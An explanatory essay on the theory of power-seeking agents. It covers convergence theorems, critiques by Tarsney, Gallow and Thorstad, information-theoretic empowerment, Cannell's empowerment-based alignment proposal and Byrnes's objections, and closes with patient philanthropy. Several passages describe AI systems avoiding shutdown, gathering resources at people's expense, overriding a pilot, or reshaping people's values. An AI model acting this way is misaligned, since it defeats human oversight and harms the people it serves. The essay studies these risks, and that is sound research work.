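Suppose the hillside could end up as forest, farms or houses. With a small endowment, the founder can give any one of them a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. With a large endowment, she can give any one of them 60% and the other two 20% each, so the large endowment is better whichever she prefers. If the extra money could only make houses more likely, she would still have more power in the sense of inclusion, but it might be no use to her if she preferred forest or farms.

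Permuted inclusion is meant to capture the idea that power doesn't depend on which particular outcomes an agent can bring about. It fails to be strictly convergent because an extra option may appeal only to agents who would have chosen that position anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. The second lottery makes going down more attractive to agents that prefer outcome 2, but doesn't attract any others.

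Real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because taking one option usually closes off others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power, such as a numerical measure would give, can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent veto an outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 gets 1/3 from the veto and 1/2 from the boost. Which position a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on whether it is more likely to be easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of its goals.

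This problem shrinks if an agent has a chance at *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No position could be better for any goal. Expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence is more predictive for agents with a real chance of nearly absolute power than for agents in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and means giving up things like a quiet private life. Even then, an agent might not seek power if doing so required large sacrifices or if its prospects were already very good.

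Having power in this sense doesn't always mean that others have less of it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People have to compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### What random desires do not favour

Gallow also begins with an agent whose desires we know nothing about, but reaches much weaker conclusions. He assumes that our expectation of how well the agent's desires are satisfied is the same for every way the world could be, that our uncertainty is symmetric around that value, and that we learn nothing about the agent's desires for some possibilities from its desires for others. In a single choice between two acts, with nothing to decide afterwards, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one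 brings a fortune and the other bankruptcy.

The result is consistent with the calculation about the doors. Each of Gallow's acts leads to one fixed lottery, and the difference between two expected utilities is as likely to be positive as negative. The door to B and C had an advantage because the agent could choose again after going through it, whereas a fortune gives no such advantage to someone who can't choose how to spend it.

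Besides these even odds, Gallow finds three biases. One, already discussed, is towards keeping one's present desires. Another, which arises when there are at least three acts to choose from, is towards acts that leave less to chance. If the agent's desires are normally distributed, the spread of our uncertainty about an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. This square root is 1 for a certain outcome, 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance, and becoming more intelligent may well leave more, since an agent can't foresee what it will decide afterwards.

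The remaining bias is towards acts that make more choices available later. Suppose the agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting. Gallow shows that this bias can lead an agent to risk its life, even though it resembles a preference for power. If the agent must choose between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette, and faces the same choice again if it survives, most of the possible plans begin with roulette. An agent that chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it is therefore much more likely to pull the trigger than to take the safe option.

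A bias can also be too small to matter. A person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either. Gallow doubts that these biases make an agent likely to wipe out humanity, because other people force decisions on us, so a world without them might offer fewer choices.

The best reply to the roulette example is that the safe option ends the game. If the agent could go on making choices after playing safe, guaranteeing its survival would no longer take away any later choices. Tarsney points out that a surviving agent can usually get whatever would have happened after its death by doing nothing, so survival normally offers every lottery that death does and some others too. Likewise, people who acquire money can usually decide later what to do with it. But anyone who replies this way concedes Gallow's main point, that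 we have to look at the particular decision to know whether survival or wealth gives the agent more to choose from.

Gallow also argues that if power is defined broadly enough, its usefulness is as trivial as the usefulness of free birthday candles. Tarsney answers that his results have consequences that aren't obvious from the definition alone. An agent will always accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain more power in the sense of interiority, so we can expect it to give up something for power, not just take it when it's free. How much it would give up depends on its utilities, which the theorems don't specify.

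### Dreamland and the problem with relabelling

Thorstad accepts the theorems of Turner and colleagues but objects to what people infer from them. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why we might fail to stop an agent that was trying to disempower humanity, but it is no reason to expect an agent to try. To fill this gap, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The best reply to Thorstad is that Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove something like this in their own model. But their proof applies to an agent that cares little enough about the region where people live, so it still needs an assumption about what the agent wants.

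His next objection replaces the off state in the corridor example with *Dreamland*, a large network of states in which the agent can do only harmless things like counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both rooms, and for most reward functions it is optimal to go there. So if we take counting states seriously, we could make agents safe by offering them Dreamland. If we think instead that a clever agent would see all these states as much the same, the number of states isn't a good guide to what agents want, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is a single state.

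One answer is to count the differences that a goal might plausibly be about, rather than states. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards depend on the items a player is carrying, such as a key or a sword, rather than on every distinct screen. A thousand states that differ only in the number of sheep would then count as one, and Dreamland would lose its advantage. The conclusion about shutdown would still hold if life outside Dreamland offers more of the differences that agents care about. But the result then depends on an assumption about which differences those are, and Thorstad thinks the argument can't do without substantive assumptions of this sort. Inclusion can't be used to rank the options, since Dreamland and the rooms each offer outcomes that the other lacks.

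Thorstad's deepest objection is that we can learn little about actual agents from relabelling their goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values gives a man who likes robbery and hates helping, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour crime, but it hardly affects the chance that someone with his upbringing would commit a crime. Similarly, an AI system with reasonably good training might reliably come to prefer being switched off to harming people, however many relabellings of its goals would favour the opposite.

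Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They say that some relabellings may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good reward functions, but that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney also says he has given no reason to think the goals of future AI systems will be anything close to random. The best defence of the count is probably that it is a starting point for someone who knows nothing else, and should carry less weight as we learn how an agent got its goals. The count is still informative if mistakes in training tend to produce goals that have little to do with the intended ones, but Thorstad is right to ignore it if they mostly produce goals close to the intended ones. These theorems don't show which is true, although Krakovna and Kramar have since extended the approach to trained agents.

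### What the agent has to know

The theorems prove that we should expect an agent to prefer the position with more options if it can choose again later, if it gives up little to keep the extra options, and if we have no reason to think it favours some outcomes over others. It will also prefer to have extra resources if they would improve its chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is. Its goals determine how much it would sacrifice for those resources and whether it would harm anyone to get them.

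These results all assume that the agent knows all its options or has enough trials to discover them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that their agent is "more or less omniscient" and leave more limited agents to later work. Tarsney's agents know the whole decision tree. Turner and Tadepalli consider programs that learn by trial and error, but only what a program has found can influence its choices. For example, the learning algorithm DQN never got out of the first room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Changing the rewards in the other rooms could not have made it leave, so it had no tendency to leave, no matter how many places it could have reached by doing so.

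Turner and colleagues discuss this problem in an appendix. It would be odd to say that everybody has the power to win the lottery just because anybody could in principle buy the winning ticket. They describe an environment with an enormous number of actions. Going left leads to a place where half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. Going right leads to a place with three endings, where one action leads to the first, one to the second, and all the others to the third. If each ending's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that knows everything can expect 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right, so it has more power on the right. An agent that explores at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so it can expect only 1/2 on the right but still 2/3 on the left.

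They therefore define a second kind of power as what the agent could achieve with the best policies it knows about. By this definition, doubling the endowment increases the founder's power only to the extent that she can find good ways to use it.

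## Why would an agent that cannot see far ahead seek power, money, influence and skills?

The theorems about power assume an agent that can find the best possible plan. Alex Turner, who proved many of them, has remarked that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can plan only a few steps ahead. An agent that could trace every consequence would not need a heuristic, because it would raise money exactly when its best plan required money.

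The founder can predict where each of her options leads for perhaps five years. She then has to compare the situations they would leave her in. None of these contains any ancient forest, so she needs some other way to score them. If a larger fund, more allies and better skills would help in most of the futures that could follow, she can prefer the situations that give her more of these, without knowing how she will use them. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) similarly advises someone who doesn't know what to do to choose actions that lead to "higher status, more power, money and control".

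She also needs a reason to believe that these things are useful. She can't follow their effects on the forest, but past experience can provide a reason. Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, says that he likes having money because he has used it to get many other things, not because of an inborn drive. The founder has seen money pay for fences, lawyers and seedlings, though she has never seen it produce a 200-year-old forest. Her inference that money will help the forest is reasonable if most problems in the next two centuries will be like those she has already seen money solve.

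People seem to make this kind of judgement easily. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most of us would say it is, even with no bottle to open, and we don't decide by imagining the rest of our lives with and without one. Salge and colleagues suggest that we rely on a proxy, something like how prepared we are.

### Scoring a chess position

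In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play chess without looking ahead to the end of the game. He estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible games, far too many for any machine to examine, so he proposed that the machine look a few moves ahead and score the resulting positions. In his example, a queen counts for 9 points, a rook for 5, a bishop or knight for 3 and a pawn for 1. The program loses half a point for each of several weaknesses in its pawns and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move open to it, which chess players call mobility. It subtracts its opponent's total from its own.

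Suppose one line of play wins a pawn but leaves the program with eight fewer legal moves. The pawn adds 1 to its score and the lost mobility subtracts 0.8, so the program takes the pawn. If it would lose twelve moves, it doesn't take the pawn.

A chess player can have more pieces than the opponent and still be checkmated. Pieces and mobility are useful scores for a chess program because they help in most of the ways the game could continue. When the program's search finds a forced checkmate, it no longer needs those scores and will give up its queen to get there, because the search now reaches the end of the game.

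A score that works in one game can fail in another. In losing chess, where players try to get rid of all their pieces, a program with Shannon's weights would play terribly. In Othello, the winner is whoever has more discs at the end, so beginners try to have more discs throughout. Strong players would often rather have fewer discs and more available moves (greater mobility), because a player who runs short of moves has to make bad ones. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, describe the discovery of mobility as a breakthrough in Othello strategy. So early on, the measure that decides the winner can be a worse guide than a count of options. Likewise, the founder might do better to judge her first decade by her fund and her allies than by the number of trees standing.

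### Saving for an unknown need

Options are worth little to someone who will choose badly among them. Suppose the founder thinks the forest will face exactly one of four threats, all equally likely: fire, disease, drought or a lawsuit over the land. She can spend her money now to prepare for one of them, which is worth 10 points if that threat comes and nothing otherwise, or 2.5 points on average.

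Alternatively, she can save the money for her successor to spend when the threat appears. Emergency measures cost more, so the money will then buy only 6 points' worth of protection, and only if the successor correctly recognises what the forest needs. If the successor does so with probability *q*, saving is worth 6*q* points on average. Saving beats preparing now if 6*q* is greater than 2.5, so *q* must exceed about 0.42.

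Saving is worth 6 points if the successor always recognises the threat, but only 1.5 if the successor has to guess and is right a quarter of the time. In that case, the founder would do better to guess for herself at the lower price. With more possible threats, her own guess is less likely to be right. If there are twenty, preparing for one is worth only half a point, so saving is better as long as the successor is right more than about 8% of the time.

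Whether she should save also depends on how likely she thinks fire is. If she puts the probability at *p*, preparing for fire is worth 10*p*, so she should save only if *p* is less than 0.6*q*. If her successor is right nine times in ten (*q* = 0.9), she should save unless she thinks fire is more than 54% likely.

The successor must also be able to spend the money. Suppose he recognises the threat 90% of the time, but there is only a 40% chance that the trustees will release the funds in time. Saving is then worth 6 × 0.9 × 0.4, or about 2.2 points, and preparing for one threat is once again the better choice.

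So a resource is a good proxy only for an agent that will know more later and will then spend what it has saved. Any losses to the fund in the meantime would make it a worse proxy. The two-door calculation in the previous section left out this condition because it assumed that an agent with a further choice would choose correctly. The founder knows what she wants but not which action will achieve it, so keeping options open is useful to her only to the extent that somebody will later be better placed to choose among them.

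### How the means differ

Money, influence, skills and formal power all keep options open, but they have different weaknesses. Money is the most flexible because it buys anything for sale, but nobody can sell the founder a 200-year-old oak wood on her own hillside. It is also by far the easiest to measure, because her bank balance is an exact figure.

Influence can get the founder things that money can't or shouldn't buy, such as planning permission. But it depends on particular people, who retire, change their minds and expect favours in return. It is also hard to measure without using it up, because she may not know how many councillors would support her until she asks them, and she may not be able to ask again.

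Skills are unusual because they tend to grow with use and nobody can confiscate them. They range from broad ones, like negotiating, to narrow ones, like thinning young oaks, and exams can measure them only roughly. They disappear when their owner dies unless she has taught them to someone, so a forestry school may be more useful than a brilliant forester for a goal 200 years away.

Formal power, the authority that comes with an office or a legal right, is flexible only within its terms. A council seat may last until the next election, while a legal restriction on land use could last for centuries. It is easy to check who holds an office but harder to work out what it lets them do. If five members of a nine-member council always vote together, the other four each have a vote but can't change any result.

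An agent that needs a single score will be tempted to use money because it is easy to count, even where influence or skill would help more. Power as Turner and colleagues define it would combine money, influence and skill into one number. But to calculate it, the founder would have to find the best policy for each of a great many goals, and she can't find the best policy for even one.

### Measuring options in bits

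Klyubin and colleagues proposed a measure that an agent can calculate by looking only a few steps ahead, which they call *empowerment*. They treat the agent's next *n* actions as a message, and what the agent perceives afterwards as the signal that arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount of information about the actions that the result could carry:

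E = max I(A; S)

Here A is the sequence of actions and S is the result. I(A; S) is their *mutual information*, the average amount that observing the result reduces uncertainty about the actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions.

If the result of each action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. An agent on a large grid might be able to move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. Klyubin and colleagues calculate that it can reach 5 cells in one step and 13 in two, so its two-step empowerment away from the edges is log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits. From a corner it can reach only 6 cells in two steps, so its empowerment there is about 2.6 bits.

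Unreliable actions add less to an agent's empowerment. A switch with two positions gives its user one bit of empowerment if it always works, but only 0.53 bits if each position produces the wrong result one time in ten. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has no empowerment.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) scales empowerment so that it can be compared with the number of bits needed to single out one of N goals, which is log₂ N if the goals are equally likely. Singling out one of the founder's four threats takes 2 bits. If she could bring about only two distinguishable results, or 1 bit, she could not have a separate response to each threat.

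That paper also lets each action depend on what has happened so far. Most earlier work assumes that the agent fixes all *n* actions in advance. That assumption leaves out the whole benefit of saving in the four-threats example, where the successor looks before choosing. Salge and colleagues expected that letting actions depend on earlier events would make little difference in most settings and require much more computation.

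Empowerment describes what an agent could do in a situation. An agent that maximises it will go where it has the most options, but the measure gives it no reason to use any of them.

### What empowered agents do

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for each cell of a 100-cell maze. When they counted one step, the score depended only on the walls next to the agent. When they counted ten steps, scores ranged from about 4.5 to 6.4 bits, or roughly 23 to 85 reachable cells. Cells with high scores tended to have a short average distance to every other cell in the maze. An agent that looked only ten steps ahead could therefore learn something about how well placed it was for longer journeys.

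A short-sighted agent can use a local score as a proxy only if the places it can't see are similar to the ones it can. Salge and colleagues describe an agent whose score depends on how many arrangements of the world it can produce within a set number of steps. The score is much higher near a box that the agent can push around, but a box too far away to reach in those steps has no effect on it. The researchers knew of no general account of when the local score can be trusted. For the founder, a large fund and friendly councillors may be a good sign for the next five years, but they are a good sign for year 150 only if money and councils still work in a similar way then.

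Counting more steps doesn't always help. In the same maze, every cell can be reached from every other within 100 steps, so an agent that counted that far would give all cells the same score and have no reason to prefer any of them. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent that can already do everything can't choose between actions by comparing how many options they leave open, so the measure is useful only to agents with limited powers or limited foresight.

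Later experiments in gridworlds, which are simple simulated mazes like this one, used the definition of power from Turner and colleagues instead. With a discount factor of 0.01, where an agent cares about almost nothing beyond its next step, all the junctions in the maze had about the same power and the dead ends had the least. With a discount factor of 0.99, power was concentrated in a few cells near the centre. These agents could always find their best policy, so the experiments varied how much they cared about the future, not how far ahead they could see. Klyubin and colleagues varied the number of steps the agent considers and found much the same pattern. In both cases, when only the near future counts, any place with several ways to turn has relatively high power, even if it is badly situated in the maze as a whole.

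Cannell (2022), in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, lists what researchers have seen agents do when their only motive is an approximation of empowerment. The agents move to the centres of rooms, use keys, open doors, escape from predators, and learn to run, hop and play games. These abilities are useful, and nobody had to specify them. But Salge and colleagues warn that an agent of this kind won't go where somebody wants it to go if that place offers few options.

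The measure can also count the wrong things. An agent that calculates empowerment from its camera images could score highly by standing in front of a mirror, because each of its movements changes what it sees. Cannell would count states of the world instead of sensations, which solves the mirror problem but not a harder one. Some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The formula treats that money as within our reach, although none of us could find the sequence. This is the lottery ticket problem that led Turner and colleagues to define power by the policies an agent knows about.

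Somebody also has to decide which results count as different. In the world with the box, Klyubin and colleagues found that an agent that could see the box had up to 7.8 bits of five-step empowerment near it, while an agent that could push the box but not see it had 5.9 bits everywhere. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a "sensor" that picks out the features of the future the agent wants to control. The founder could use one to count only different states of the hillside. But, as with Dreamland, the count would then depend partly on what she wants, and she would lose some of the generality that made options attractive as a proxy.

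An agent built to maximise empowerment seeks power for its own sake. In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that this is a separate explanation of power-seeking from the usual one, in which power is a means to later reward. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, such an agent prefers the one where it has more control.

They also argue that an idealised learning agent called Self-AIXI comes to maximise empowerment just by improving its policy. Their proof concerns a standard approximation to empowerment, which falls short by an amount that depends on how far the agent's policy is from the best one. This shortfall disappears as the agent learns, but that only makes the approximation accurate for the situation the agent is in. The proof doesn't show that the agent moves to situations where it has more options.

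### Is power the best long-run proxy?

Cannell argues that the further ahead agents plan, the more similar the best plans for different goals become, until almost all of them follow the same path of gaining power. Errors accumulate in predictions about specific distant goals, whereas power is useful whatever those goals turn out to be. He therefore considers empowerment the most robust proxy an agent could have. He thinks it largely escapes Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is used as a target.

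In the discussion of his essay, Cannell states this as a limit. Let V(wₜ) be how good the world is at time *t* by the agent's true values, P(wₜ) the agent's power at that time, and β the discount factor. He says that, for a wide class of values, the plan that maximises the sum of βᵗP(wₜ) approaches the plan that maximises the sum of βᵗV(wₜ) as β approaches 1.

Cannell presents this as a consequence of convergence theorems, but the theorems in the previous section don't establish it. They only compare how many goals favour each option, and the option with more power doesn't always have more goals in its favour. The limit also describes a very patient agent that plans perfectly, and such an agent doesn't need a proxy.

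A more basic difficulty with the two sums is that a plan that maximises power at every moment never gives any up, while a plan for growing a forest has to turn money into trees at some point. The founder and someone who wants to build a chess school might raise money in exactly the same way for thirty years. Whether either succeeds depends on what they do afterwards, when their plans are completely different.

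In his replies to Byrnes, Cannell gives a more defensible version: if the gap between gaining power and using it is long enough, maximising power today is equivalent to maximising one's ability to serve one's values later. This is close to the lesson of the four threats, and like that lesson it holds only if the agent knows more by the time it can use its power, and then uses it.

He also accepts that the proxy doesn't cover everything people want, which is why his title says "almost". Someone who buys an expensive meal to eat alone gives up some power for pleasure, and an agent concerned only with power would advise against it. He would combine empowerment for the long term with a model of what people want in the short term, which he expects to be much easier to learn.

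### Giving power to someone else

Cannell, who aims to make AI safe, argues that if power helps with almost all long-term goals, the designers of an advanced AI system don't have to teach it exactly what people value. They can have it increase people's power, which people will then use for whatever they value.

Cannell describes a small earlier version of this, in which Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained an assistant to increase the number of states that another agent, the leader, could reach. The assistant did not know what the leader wanted. In a gridworld, it opened a door for the leader and moved aside so the leader could reach a large reward at the end of a tunnel. In a game of tag, assistants trained this way protected their leader better than assistants trained with direct supervision.

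When the assistant considered fewer steps, it blocked the leader from entering the tunnel. It may have done so because an agent can reach 13 cells in two steps in the open, but only 5 from the middle of a tunnel one cell wide. An assistant that counts two steps would treat entering the tunnel as a loss of options, even though the leader had a good reason to go in.

A commenter on Cannell's essay gives another example. *Assistance via Empowerment*, a 2020 paper, describes a copilot for people landing a simulated spacecraft. The copilot tried both to land and to keep the pilot empowered. With too much weight on empowerment, it overrode the pilot and hovered, because a craft in the air can go in more directions than one on the ground. The commenter says that people often want to commit themselves to something at the cost of their options, as protesters do when they tie themselves to a tree.

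Cannell replies that the copilot did help at other settings and that the game is too short to test his claim. A pilot with limited fuel, who would die in a crash but could live for years after landing, would keep more options by landing. This is a fair point, but it makes the right behaviour depend on how far ahead the copilot counts options. The commenter doubts that there is a good general answer to how far that should be. If the cut-off is too early, the copilot hovers, and if it is too late, a similar assistant would never let anyone spend their savings.

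### Hoarding, and whose values survive

Byrnes bases his main objection on this problem of spending. Suppose that people ultimately want a future full of things like truth, friendship, fun and kittens, and want power as a means to it. An AI system that wants people to be as powerful as possible agrees with them while they are accumulating power, but disagrees once they start to "cash in" that power for the things they want. They could always have more power later by not spending it now, so the AI system would never favor spending it.

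Cannell imagines that the AI first makes people very powerful, and they then do as they like. Byrnes agrees this would be wonderful but doubts it would happen. While the AI was making people powerful, it would foresee that they were going to spend their power and could still prevent this, perhaps by changing them until they wanted nothing but power.

In a comment on Cannell's essay, Charlie Steiner compares changing values to water running downhill. Many rivers lead to the ocean, and water that reaches it no longer shows where it came from. An AI that cared only about Steiner's power would prefer him to end up the same, with a means in place of his original goals, whether he began as a human being, a sadist or a machine that wanted paperclips. Empowerment was proposed as a proxy because it suits almost any values, which also means that an AI maximising it has no reason to preserve any particular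 ones.

Cannell answers that an AI much more capable than people could make them rich directly, and would gain little by making them greedier. He adds that it would have to keep them recognisably the same people, since otherwise it would be empowering different people. He also argues that the values that differ most from empowerment are the ones most likely to change over time anyway. Byrnes, commenting on the essay, replies that those values may decide whether the future is full of paperclips or of flourishing people, so we care a great deal about how they change, even if we expect them to.

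His most effective answer is to set a date. If the designers told the AI to maximise people's power in 2048, it would have no objection to whatever they did with that power in 2049. Byrnes grants that this would avoid the particular problem he had raised. It works for the same reason that a chess program can safely count pieces. In both cases, something determines when the agent stops relying on the proxy.

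However, setting a date doesn't protect people's values before that date. In his earlier comment, Byrnes imagines an AI that spends Monday gathering resources and gives them to someone on Tuesday, and another that spends Monday brainwashing the person to be hungrier for power. Either could leave the person with more power from Tuesday on, and Byrnes could not see how the formula would allow the first and rule out the second. Cannell's requirement that people stay the same might distinguish the two cases, but only with a standard for which changes are acceptable, and that standard would have to refer to people's values.

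Another commenter on the essay describes a case where the formula goes wrong even though nobody's values change. A person sits in front of a machine that scrambles whatever they type and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each message would lead to a different future, so the person's empowerment would be enormous. In terms of the four threats, they have a huge fund, but they could only guess which message would lead to a future they liked.

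AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano's idea of *flexible influence* fits these objections better. It means influence over the future that people can decide later how to use. Christiano wanted to know whether people could compete with AI systems that have bad goals, given that people don't yet know what they want in the long run. He proposed as a working assumption that a group of people with similar resources could copy any strategy such a system might use to gain influence, and gain about as much flexible influence themselves.

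The person at the scrambling machine has influence in the sense of channel capacity, but can't use it to carry out a decision. If an AI altered people to want only power, they could carry out their decisions, but those wouldn't be the decisions they would have made unaltered. Byrnes would rather have an AI that cares about human flourishing and gives people power because it can see that this helps. The founder has a similar choice when she writes her foundation's charter. If she tells her trustees only to keep the foundation as rich and influential as possible, they will have no reason ever to pay for a firebreak, but if she lets them spend as they see fit, the money will serve the forest only as long as the trustees want a forest.

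## How well do resources and short-run measures stand in for far-future results?

Real donors face the founder's choice between preparing for one threat now and saving for whatever comes. The economist Philip Trammell advocates *patient philanthropy*, investing money for years or even centuries before giving it away. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018) starts with a donor who expects to learn nothing in the meantime. Roughly, such a donor should wait if investments grow faster than the cost of doing a given amount of good. If investments earn 5% a year after inflation and that cost rises by 2% a year, a sum invested for 50 years will do about 4.3 times as much good as it would today.

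The rate of pure time preference (RPTP) is the rate at which people care less about something merely because it comes later. Most people would rather have things sooner, so borrowers have to pay them to wait. A donor who cares equally about every century can collect that payment without minding the delay.

But Trammell thinks that learning is a far stronger reason to save than interest. We have no good way to forecast the long-run effects of our actions, but our successors may have one. The founder saves for the same reason, since she can't tell which of the four threats will come.

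Donors also have to think about each other. Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, considers a donor whose spending affects how less patient funders of the same cause spend. For example, if the founder pays for fences this year, the council may spend its forestry budget on something else. She might get more trees for her money by waiting until the council has spent its share.

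### What the case for saving assumes

American shares have returned about 7% a year after inflation since 1926, but the United States was a lucky market. The worldwide figure from 1900 to 2019 was about 5%, and some stock exchanges disappeared. A fund that never spends also cannot outgrow the economy forever. If it started with a thousandth of the world's wealth and grew by 7% a year while total wealth grew by 3.5%, it would own everything after a little over 200 years.

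Uncertainty about returns makes saving look better on average. Suppose a fund is equally likely to grow by 0% or 6% a year for 50 years. The average rate of 3% would multiply the money by 4.4. But the fund will either stay the same size or grow to 18.4 times its size, and the average of those outcomes is 9.7 times. Much of the apparent benefit of waiting therefore comes from the cases where the fund becomes very large, which are also the cases where an extra dollar may do the least good, because the best projects already have money.

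Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines giving $10 billion to poor people now and letting them invest it. At 7% a year, they or their heirs would have about $8.7 trillion after a century, the same amount the donor would have had by investing it. If they would rather spend the money now, it is hard to see how the donor helps them by making them wait. This is a good objection to waiting for returns, but it is weaker when the donor is waiting to learn something or when, as with the forest, there is nobody to give the money to.

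Some learning takes effort, however. Better climate science will arrive whatever the founder does, but nobody will find out which oaks do well on her hillside unless someone plants a few. She also has to assume that good opportunities will still exist when she is ready for them. The charity evaluator GiveWell put the cost of saving a life with bed nets at $2,300 in both 2012 and 2019, so that opportunity didn't get more expensive, but a neighbour's field may come up for sale only once.

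People can save things other than money. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses the term *career capital* for the skills, connections and credentials that put someone in a better position to do good later. A graduate who practises land law for ten years before joining the founder's foundation is building career capital, but it will only be useful there if the law is still relevant and the graduate still wants the job. A donor can guard against a change of heart by putting money in a trust, but the graduate can't do this with skills. Rough estimates for the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, suggest that about 10% drift away each year. At that rate, only about 35% would remain after ten years.

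### What happens to savings over 50 years

In the four-threats example, preparing for one threat was worth 2.5 points, and saving was worth 6*q*, where *q* is the chance that the founder's successor recognises the threat. The value for saving assumed the money would still be there. Now suppose the threat comes in 50 years, and each year there is a fixed chance that the fund collapses, a government seizes it, or new trustees use it for another purpose.

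If the chance is 1% a year, the fund has a 60.5% chance of surviving 50 years with its purpose intact (0.99⁵⁰). Saving is then worth about 3.6*q*, so *q* must exceed about 0.69, compared with 0.42 before. If the chance is 2% a year, the fund's chance of surviving falls to 36.4%. Saving is then worth at most 2.2 points, so the founder should prepare now even if her successor would never make a mistake. Saving can be the better choice only if the chance is below about 1.7% a year.

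Investment returns can offset these losses on average. A fund that grew 2% a year faster than the cost of protection would almost exactly make up for a 2% yearly chance of losing everything. But the founder has only one forest to protect, and in nearly two-thirds of cases she would have no money when the fire came. In the rest, she might have more than she could use. Relying on returns makes more sense for a donor who can always find more people to help.

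So it matters a great deal whether the yearly rate is 1% or 2%, and the evidence isn't good enough to tell which. The philosopher Toby Ord guesses that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century is one in six, or about 0.2% a year. That is a reasonable minimum, since few funds would survive such an event. Between 3% and 5% of American nonprofits close each year, and at 4%, only 13% would last 50 years. The rate is probably lower for a foundation that lives on its own investments, because most nonprofits have to keep raising money. But closures counted in a peaceful period don't reflect wars, revolutions and hyperinflation, which can ruin many foundations at once.

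Older institutions give a longer record, but people disagree about what it shows. In the forum discussion *Perhaps the many failed philanthropies were not meant to be permanent?*, Trammell and a critic of patient philanthropy argue about the failure of past charities, including waqfs (Islamic charitable endowments). Trammell questions whether the failed charities were all meant to last. Another claim in the discussion is that a new waqf could have a reasonable chance of lasting a thousand years even if a billion others had failed, but this is true only if the new one differs from the others in some way that matters. More encouragingly, the will of Wellington R. Burt, a Michigan timber baron who died in 1919, kept most of his fortune from his descendants until 2011.

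Money can also go unspent on its intended purpose. Fortune (2025) describes a report on the Giving Pledge, a public promise by billionaires to give away at least half their wealth. Most pledgers' wealth has grown faster than their donations. In 2023, 44 foundations connected with the pledgers held $120 billion and paid out a median of 9.2%. That is fairly quick for a foundation, so much of the delay may come from wealth the donors have not yet given to anyone.

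Some people want the law to prevent such delays. Max Daniel's *US bill limiting patient philanthropy?* discusses a Senate bill and the coalition that wants foundations to spend more each year. A rule like that could make the founder's successor spend the money before anyone knew what the threat was, even though it wouldn't take the money away.

### Does anyone know whether more power will help?

Trammell's case for waiting begins with our inability to forecast the distant effects of our actions, but the distant effects of gaining money and influence may be just as hard to forecast. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. In an influential paper from 2000, James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who, on a whim, spares a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

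Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), explains why even trivial acts have long-run effects. If you help an old lady across the road, you delay both of you by a few seconds. You each slightly delay other people, and before long somebody conceives a different child than they otherwise would have. Everything that child does is partly a result of your help. Greaves argues that these effects neither fade nor cancel out, though some philosophers have hoped they would. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to make the world one unit better or worse, the total will on average be about 80 units away from zero.

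Greaves nevertheless thinks that we can ignore effects of this kind when we make decisions. Helping the old lady could lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her is equally likely to lead to one. Together, these possibilities don't affect which act has the higher expected value.

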